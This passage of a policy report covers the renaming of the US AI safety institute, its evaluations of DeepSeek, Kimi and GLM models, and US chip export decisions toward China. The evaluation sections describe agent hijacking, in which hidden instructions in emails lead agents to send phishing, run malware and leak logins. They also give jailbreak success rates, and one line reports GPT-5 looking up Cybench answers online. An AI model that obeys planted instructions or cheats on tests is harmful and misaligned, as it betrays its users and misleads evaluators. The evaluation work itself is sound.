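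The prediction was too gloomy. The network continued with the United States as a member, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety", which suits the Trump administration, but the administration may not be solely responsible for the change. Britain had renamed its institute ten months earlier and told it to stop working on bias and disinformation. "Measurement" also fairly describes what the members can usefully do together, since they can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on what governments should do about the result.

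### A new label or a new purpose

MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had fought the staff cuts, welcomed the June 2025 announcement as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The group had an interest in calling the outcome a success, but the agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks support its view, as does the fact that the institute stayed inside NIST. MeriTalk also read Lutnick's announcement as a sign that he would not abandon safety concerns.

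Some lawmakers in both parties had backed legislation to rename AISI before the Trump administration renamed it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, said in February 2025 that he would reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

A month after his first article, Carvao argued the opposite. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (2025) describes a pivot from reducing long-term risks and holding developers accountable to putting innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". Stanciuc likewise called the change more than cosmetic. The strongest evidence for this view is that Lutnick's statement includes tasks AISI never had, especially assessing adversaries' AI and resisting foreign rules, which a change of name alone would not have required. The renegotiated agreements also support it, though without comparing the old and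 new texts it is hard to know how much the companies' obligations changed.

"Above all" goes too far, however, because CAISI continued to examine unreleased American models for dangerous abilities, which is slow, expensive work with no obvious use in a campaign against regulation. It is fairest to say that Lutnick kept AISI's methods and most of its domestic work, gave that work a new justification, and added a foreign mission focused on competition.

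Changes to the institute's partner consortium support this mixed view. AISI had brought together more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations to help develop its guidelines. On 29 May 2026 NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and gave it new goals, including "promoting the use of U.S.-developed AI technology". Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. But NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security and set up another to study AI's risks and impacts.

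A third new group will work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on misinformation and faulty reasoning in language models, so that intelligence analysts can rely on the models. Less than a year earlier, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guide to AI risks.

It is hard to say how much any of these groups has achieved. NIST had shared no records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

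By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is much easier to accept this as only a change of label than the 2025 renaming, which came with a new list of duties. The 2026 name followed a change of vocabulary across the government. The State Department also ordered its staff to use "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

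## What the renamed institute found when it tested Chinese models

DeepSeek was the first company CAISI evaluated under its new mandate to assess adversaries' AI. CAISI published the 69-page evaluation on 30 September 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models. Officials had been accusing the company since January, and the evaluation gave them measurements, some of which supported their accusations much better than others.

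### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method). Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

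Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the testers downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on their own machines instead of using the company's service. The results therefore apply only to the models. The tests did not examine what happens to data that people type into DeepSeek's app, which might also have filters that the downloaded models lack.

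In December CAISI reprinted the scores on eight of the benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
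| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

DeepSeek V3.1 lost to the best American model on all eight benchmarks. NIST wrote that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in cyber and software, which seems to be a relative difference, not one in percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, the American model scored 66.7 per cent and V3.1 scored 54.8, a lead of 22 per cent but only 12 points. The lead was 84 per cent, or 33.5 points, on Cybench and barely a point on MMLU-Pro.

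The results depend a good deal on which American model V3.1 is compared with. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks. It beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six and lost only on the two cyber tests. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers could reasonably have preferred V3.1 to gpt-oss, at least on ability.

The finding on cost was the least durable. NIST said that one American model, which Axios identifies as OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 mini, cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. CAISI used different American models to compare cost and performance, so the headlines alone could wrongly suggest that a single model was both far better and cheaper.

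CAISI based the comparison on the prices companies charge for access to their models, according to Crypto News Navigator, which adds that DeepSeek had just released newer models and cut its prices by more than half. If a task cost a dollar with V3.1, it would cost 65 cents with GPT-5 mini. At half the old price, DeepSeek would charge 50 cents, 23 per cent less than GPT-5 mini.

### What "12 times more likely" means

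The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested how well the models resisted jailbreaking and agent hijacking. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while working for its user, such as an email, and the agent obeys them.

Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow hijackers' instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

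In the jailbreaking test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of malicious requests and an American model to 8 per cent, which is again a ratio of about 12. NIST gave both rates, and they show that R1-0528's safeguards had almost completely failed. The ratio alone would not show this, because a model that responded to 6 per cent of requests would also be 12 times worse than one that responded to half of 1 per cent, and most people would consider both fairly safe.

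NIST's announcement gives only the ratio for hijacking. Since no model can fail more than 100 per cent of the time, the American average can't have been above about 8 per cent. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives one pair of rates from the full evaluation. V3.1 failed 48 per cent of the phishing tests and the leading American model failed none, so the difference can't be expressed as a ratio without dividing by zero.

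### Chinese government narratives

CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI wrote its own test because no standard one existed.

In June 2025 the China Media Project (2025) cited independent data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released. CAISI later called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

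When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so these figures don't match the earlier ones. An American firm using the model in English would see far less propaganda than someone using it in Chinese.

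The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance from them. This guidance is therefore a more serious problem for companies that download and adapt a model.

### Lutnick's version

Lutnick's statement accompanying the evaluation went well beyond it. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk reports that CAISI had described its results as preliminary and said it was not endorsing any model.

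The phrase "trailing far behind" was fair for cyber tasks but wrong for general knowledge. CAISI had tested only one company from one country, which is no basis for a warning about foreign AI in general, since that warning would also cover French models CAISI had not examined.

NIST was more careful than Lutnick in its announcement, saying that the security and censorship problems "may" pose a risk to developers, consumers and national security. But it listed these problems alongside performance, price and popularity, noting that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. It presented DeepSeek's weak safeguards as a defect in a competitor's product and did not suggest discussing them with China.

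China hawks in Congress found the evaluation useful. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment the United States had spent years trying to remove.

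### Objections to the method

The harshest published criticism was Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes models with the restrictions removed, so he has an interest in defending open weights, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

He complained, wrongly, that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. It included gpt-oss, but one American open model is too little evidence to tell whether the weak safeguards were peculiar to DeepSeek or common to open models. Hartford thinks they are common, and says gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak. NIST's announcement does not give a separate jailbreaking score for gpt-oss.

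He also objected that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. That is reasonable if the aim was to measure bias in general, but the AI Action Plan had asked specifically about Chinese propaganda. He said the propaganda appears because a model trained on Chinese data will reflect Chinese views. The Swedish agency's testers concluded that they were seeing deliberate guidance of public opinion as well as ordinary censorship.

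Hartford's criticism is stronger on data. He argues that CAISI blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app and a downloaded copy of the model, which sends no data to China. He adds that the evaluation contains no evidence of backdoors or spying. CAISI had been instructed to look for backdoors, and NIST announced none. Failing to find a backdoor doesn't prove that a model has none, and in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Still, CAISI's tests did not support some of the more frightening claims about DeepSeek.

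His last complaint was that outsiders cannot check private benchmarks. That is true, but questions from public ones can end up in a model's training data, and models can also cheat by looking up the answers online. NIST later checked its records and found three cases in which GPT-5 had done this on Cybench, a public benchmark, and none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so even if all three cases came from a single run, they would account for at most 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

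### The later evaluations

CAISI published results on four more Chinese models by the end of July 2026, all of them open-weight or about to be.

| Published | Model and developer | Overall ability | Cyber ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with GPT-5, about 8 months old | One benchmark, 32% against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
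| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) | Level with GPT-5.2, about 6 months old | Level with Opus 4.6, about 4 months old |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Not tested | Above GLM-5.2, well below the newest American models |

The evaluation of V4 Pro is the most useful check on CAISI's first evaluation because it partly reversed the findings. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American model in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. CAISI said plainly that the Chinese model was more cost-efficient, though this contradicted a main theme of the 2025 announcement. The write-up contains no statement from Lutnick.

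In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had matched American models about two months old, but CAISI found a lag of eight months. The difference came mostly from the choice of benchmarks. On three mathematics tests V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On ARC-AGI-2, a mostly secret test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

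V4 Pro's developers may have trained it on material resembling the public tests, or the mathematics tests may have become too easy to separate good models from the best. Either would be a reason to trust the harder, private tests more. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed item response theory, a method that exam researchers use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

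p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the results of 35 models. On its ability scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve 50 per cent of the time, and about 60 per cent of the time on one that V4 Pro would solve 10 per cent of the time.

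### Better safeguards in one Chinese model

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains CAISI's most favourable verdict on a Chinese model's security. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones, against attacks that CAISI's software adapted to each model. It also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a public jailbreak. So Chinese and open-weight models do not inevitably have the failure that CAISI had measured in DeepSeek's models.

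The rest of the assessment was less reassuring. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten practical tasks in developing attacks on software, without saying that the purpose was malicious, and the model refused none of them. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so CAISI described these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

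CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with any extra filters their developers run, and the Chinese models' without such filters. This matches how customers would use each product, since GLM-5.2 comes with no filter when downloaded. But the results compare products and do not show which model is better trained to refuse. To be fair to Z.ai when testing ability, CAISI used the company's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, which raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10 per cent.

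*Security Stress Test*, published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that attempts to get past V4 Pro's safeguards succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time, with little loss in the quality of the answers. FAR.AI tested the model through DeepSeek's own service, so the weakness is not limited to downloaded copies.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

The estimated gap fell from eight months in May to six in July, but CAISI's July figures give little reason to think the real gap had narrowed by that much. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had almost the same scores in software, science and mathematics, with most differences inside the margin of error. CAISI's July benchmarks also left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2 was clearly better than V4 Pro only on the cyber test used for both, scoring 39 per cent against 32.

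In cyber work, Chinese models were only a short time behind American ones, but they were much less capable. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. The leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In 41 attempts, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs, while the American models achieved it 20 times on average.

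The two institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that K3's overall cyber rating came from a single benchmark.

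Later estimates from elsewhere differ. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap in October at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested in November that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind.

These figures can be reconciled, because an average over hard tests will show a larger gap than one over easy tests. GLM-5.2 was 4 points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA, a science test on which both scored near the maximum, and 36 points behind on PortBench. CAISI's figure of eight months, or six, is probably the better guide to difficult practical work, but neither figure fits Lutnick's claim of American dominance very well. The House committees wrote in November that cost and near-frontier performance were driving Americans to Chinese models.

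### A common danger or a reason to buy American

Hijacking affects American models too. In an earlier post on how to test for it, NIST reported that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but that new attacks designed for the upgraded version succeeded far more often. The lesson for all developers was that testers must keep inventing new attacks. After the DeepSeek evaluation, NIST still described hijacking as a growing risk for AI agents in general, but added that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than the leading American ones.

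Chinese testers were also worried about some of the same models. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine medium risk and only four lower, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It published most of its results without naming the models, which makes them hard to compare with CAISI's. Institutes of the two governments tested the safety of Chinese models within three months of each other, but Lutnick presented the American results only as a reason to avoid the models.

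CAISI's defenders later used the same argument. On 26 June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the institute to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) praised its work on DeepSeek for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms", and asked the White House to let it continue. Earlier that month Trump had ordered the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models.

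CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the following month, so any order to stop did not block all findings on Chinese models. In November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news. The public had detailed safety results for GLM-5.2, but for American models it had mostly the scores CAISI used for comparison.

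## Whether chip export decisions matched the stated aim

The gap that CAISI measured between Chinese and American models depends partly on chips, and the US government decides which American chips China may buy. Chinese developers train their models overwhelmingly on American chips, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Training one of the biggest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to Fluegel. Developers need more chips to answer customers' questions with the finished model, which is called inference, and to experiment with new designs. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its computing power for research. An advantage in chips tends to grow, since better products bring in money that pays for more research.

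Officials who promised "dominance" could mean either of two policies. One is to keep China behind by denying it advanced chips, as Sullivan had tried to do. The other is to keep the whole world, including China, dependent on American chips, so that American companies earn the money and Chinese chipmakers never replace them. Selling Nvidia's chips to China would violate the first policy but advance the second.

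### The H20, April to August 2025

The administration at first tightened controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to sell China Nvidia's H20, AMD's MI308 and similar chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a weakened chip to comply with Biden's controls. It expected the new restriction to cost it $5.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, according to Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

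Nvidia said the government was worried that the H20 could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The chip is slow at training but exchanges data very quickly with memory and other chips, so it is good at inference and easy to link in large numbers. The Institute for Progress argued that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, was already running H20s at a site where it trained a large model, and that this very probably broke the American limits on chips for supercomputers. Chinese companies had been ordering more H20s because of demand for DeepSeek's cheap models, so the restriction cost American business real money.

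On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden had issued in his last week in office. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would burden companies and insult dozens of countries with "second-tier status". Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it "out of the hands of our adversaries". That day Commerce also warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

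This policy of making friendly countries depend on American chips while denying them to China was coherent, but it lasted only two months. In July Nvidia said the government would license H20 sales to China after all. Lutnick told CNBC on 15 July that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", as Rabello (2025) reported in *Lutnick*. He said the United States was not selling China its three best chips and that the H20 was about "fourth best".

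Lutnick also gave Reuters a different reason, saying that the government had put the H20 in the trade deal "with the magnets", according to PC Gamer's *The US squeezed Nvidia's AI chip export deal with China into negotiations*. These magnets are made from rare earths, metals for which American manufacturers depend on China. In June he had said that once China delivered rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures", according to Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025), in *Lutnick says US China trade truce deals imminent*. Both reasons may be true, but only the trade deal explains the timing, because the H20 was as useful in a supercomputer in July as it had been in April.

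China was less keen on the H20 than Lutnick had hoped. That month, its internet regulator alleged that the chip might contain backdoors, which Nvidia denied, and officials later cautioned Chinese companies against buying it.

### The H200 decision

In November 2025 Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip from the company's newest generation, Blackwell. He said nobody but the United States would have the most advanced chips. The same month, the Commerce Department suspended a set of wider export controls for one year, six weeks after issuing them, according to the Federal Register.

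On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, Hopper. The US government would take a 25 per cent cut, up from the 15 per cent it had proposed in August, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Trump said the sales would create jobs and "keep America's lead in AI". He also accused Biden of making companies build "degraded" products that nobody wanted, The National (2025) reported.

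Someone familiar with the decision told Reuters that officials saw it as a compromise. They did not want to send Blackwells, but they thought that sending nothing would help Huawei sell its chips in China. The government planned to collect its share as an import tax when the chips stopped in the United States for a security review on their way from Taiwan to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this route.

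On the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department said it had broken up a China-linked smuggling ring that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

Commerce put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for such chips, and they would now judge each application on its merits. To qualify, an exporter had to certify that:

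- American customers would not have to wait longer for their orders
- making the chips for China would not take factory capacity from American buyers
- shipments to China and Macau would be at most half of what American customers had received of the same product
- the buyer would screen anyone using the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from every shipment

The Commerce Department's rule allowed chip sales to China, but the department described its aims in terms that would suit a policy of denying them. It wrote that it was acting to maintain American "technological superiority", and it wanted the conditions on sales to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not overtake those of the United States.

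The cap on H200 sales to China was generous. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia may have sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow China about 1 million. The Institute for Progress expected that China would buy more than 2 million in a year without a limit.

### How the chips compare

Export rules measure a chip by its "total processing performance", the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H200 can do nearly 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The scores in this table come from MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), and most of the comparisons come from the Institute for Progress.

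| Chip | US decision | Published performance |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Restricted in April 2025, allowed that summer | Scores about 2,400; weak at training, competitive at inference |
| H200 | Allowed in December 2025 | Scores about 15,800, or 6.6 times the H20; 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip at the time |
| B300, the top Blackwell chip | Withheld | Gives about 1.5 times as much training per dollar as the H200, and up to 5 times as much inference |

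Nvidia advertised its newer Blackwell chips as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. The Institute for Progress found that this figure compared Blackwells at their best with H200s at their worst, and ignored the H200's lower price. A Chinese company could match an American training cluster by buying more H200s, which would cost about 50 per cent more.

That estimate assumes developers train with 8-bit numbers. Unlike Hoppers, Blackwells can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise. If American developers learned to train that way, the H200 would give only about a fifth as much training per dollar as the B300. Nvidia has since begun shipping a newer generation, Vera Rubin, which Trump also kept out of the deal, so the H200 is now two generations behind.

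### Few orders from China

When Trump made the announcement, Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warned that "Beijing still has to let them in". Chinese commentators disagreed about whether it should, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. Supporters of buying the H200 thought Chinese AI would fall badly behind without it. Opponents feared becoming dependent again, and their best example was the H20, which Washington had allowed, restricted and then allowed again. By restricting the H20 in April 2025, the administration had given Beijing a good reason to resist the dependence that Lutnick wanted in July.

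Few orders followed, and on 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia could easily afford to stop, since it forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter assuming no data-centre computing sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

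### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department had been tightening the rules on Chinese companies abroad. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But that guidance covered only chips a company obtained for itself, not chips it rented.

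Commerce restricted renting on 16 November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Computing power counts as significant at a combined performance score of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than a frontier model needs. Data centres already supplying that much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Commerce exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

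Commerce also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk that buyers would pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. In the same document, Commerce formally repealed Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after promising to. The administration had objected to that rule partly because it demoted friendly countries, and was now singling out five of them, though with a much narrower measure.

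A scandal may have influenced the timing of the Commerce Department's move to restrict AI chip sales abroad. Jensen Huang had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Reports had linked him to an executive at Megaspeed, a Chinese company that had made $12 billion in AI chip deals with Nvidia. Some of those chips may have gone to China.

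Commerce's stated reason was that rivals could use advanced AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. Biden had worried about these harms too, but Commerce presented them as threats from particular countries, not as dangers those countries also faced.

In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Commerce Department endorsed both denial of access to American technology and its worldwide adoption. It also noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely disclaim their own rules this way, which suggests that Lutnick's department was not enthusiastic.

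The new rule fits the aim of denying Chinese companies American technology much better than the aim of keeping them dependent on it. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia still relies on American technology, and the data centre can cut it off at any time. That is harder once the chips are in China. An administration that wanted Chinese companies to be dependent should have preferred renting chips to selling them.

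### The arguments for selling and for refusing

Huang, the best-known advocate of selling, argued that export controls encouraged China to develop its own chips and shut American companies out of the market, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia stood to make a great deal of money if he prevailed, but his argument still deserves an answer. Huawei's chips depend on unreliable software that is hard to fix, and Chinese developers with a choice would mostly avoid them. Refusing to sell those developers Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers and practice that it might not otherwise get. Lutnick's remark about addiction relies on the same idea, since switching is expensive for developers who have built everything on American technology.

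The best reply to the case for selling American chips to China is that Huawei was already selling all the advanced chips it could make. The Institute for Progress estimated that China would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, and that Huawei would not have a chip to match Nvidia's H200 before the end of 2027. Beijing would also keep buying Chinese chips whatever Nvidia did. On these assumptions, American sales would add to China's computing power without taking business from Huawei.

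The institute estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The actual rule limited sales, so the US lead would have shrunk less even if China had bought all the rule allowed. The argument about production is still strong because it weakens the case for dependence even if one accepts that case's aim, at least until Huawei can make far more chips.

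Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in the council's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that chip controls are the only American policy that can slow Chinese AI, since China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity. He estimates that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in a year. Chinese companies might then build data centres around the world and compete with American cloud providers, which would also undermine the American export drive.

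His colleague Zongyuan Zoe Liu doubted that China would stay dependent for long. She thinks Beijing buys foreign technology to learn from it while building its own, and that China learns from each American reversal that Washington will back down under pressure. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, predicted that China would copy Nvidia's chips and try to destroy the company. Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce official under Barack Obama, called it "a terrible mistake" to trade national security for commercial advantage.

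### What the decisions followed

The administration did not follow either theory consistently. It denied chips to China in April 2025, November 2025 and November 2026, but permitted sales in July and December 2025. Five months after Lutnick said China would not get even the third-best chip, Trump approved sales of the H200, which Reuters described as Nvidia's second best.

Trade bargaining explains the H20 reversal better than either theory, because Lutnick said openly that it was part of a deal. The evidence for bargaining is weaker in the H200 decision. Trump told Xi about the decision and said Xi "responded positively", but mentioned nothing that China had given in return. The 25 per cent fee suggests that Trump also saw the sales as a source of revenue.

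Morrison Foerster sees more continuity, describing a gradual expansion of the controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That is a fair description of the change between 2022 and November 2026, and the administration never agreed to sell China Nvidia's newest generation of chips. But the H200 decision loosened the controls substantially. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations took it as a sign that one side was winning an argument inside the administration over how to view Beijing, and he warned that policy could swing back, as it partly did eleven months later.

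In Paris, Vance had promised to close the "pathways" by which adversaries could obtain dangerous AI capabilities. The administration closed one in November 2026 by restricting access to rented chips, but it had earlier opened another by approving H200 exports. If that approval did little for China, Beijing's reluctance to buy the chips was a large part of the reason.

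## The record of US–China talks on AI, 2025–2026

While the administration was changing its policy on chips in 2025, it said little to Beijing about the dangers of AI. American and Chinese officials attended some of the same events, including the Paris summit and the Security Council debate in September, but mostly used them to criticise each other's policies. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. AFP reported in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, in May 2026 that little further cooperation had followed.

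Trump and Xi had an opportunity to change this when they met in South Korea at the end of October 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on their deal begins with China's trade commitments to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, lift export controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chipmakers. If the two leaders also discussed the risks of AI, little came of it. The trade negotiators later took charge of the AI talks.

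Unofficial contacts fared better. In "track two" dialogues, academics and former officials from both countries meet without representing their governments, so they can speak more freely but can't commit their governments to anything. R. David Edelman had taken part in one on AI and national security for seven years when he discussed it in *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast episode from the summer of 2026.

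### Beijing, May 2026

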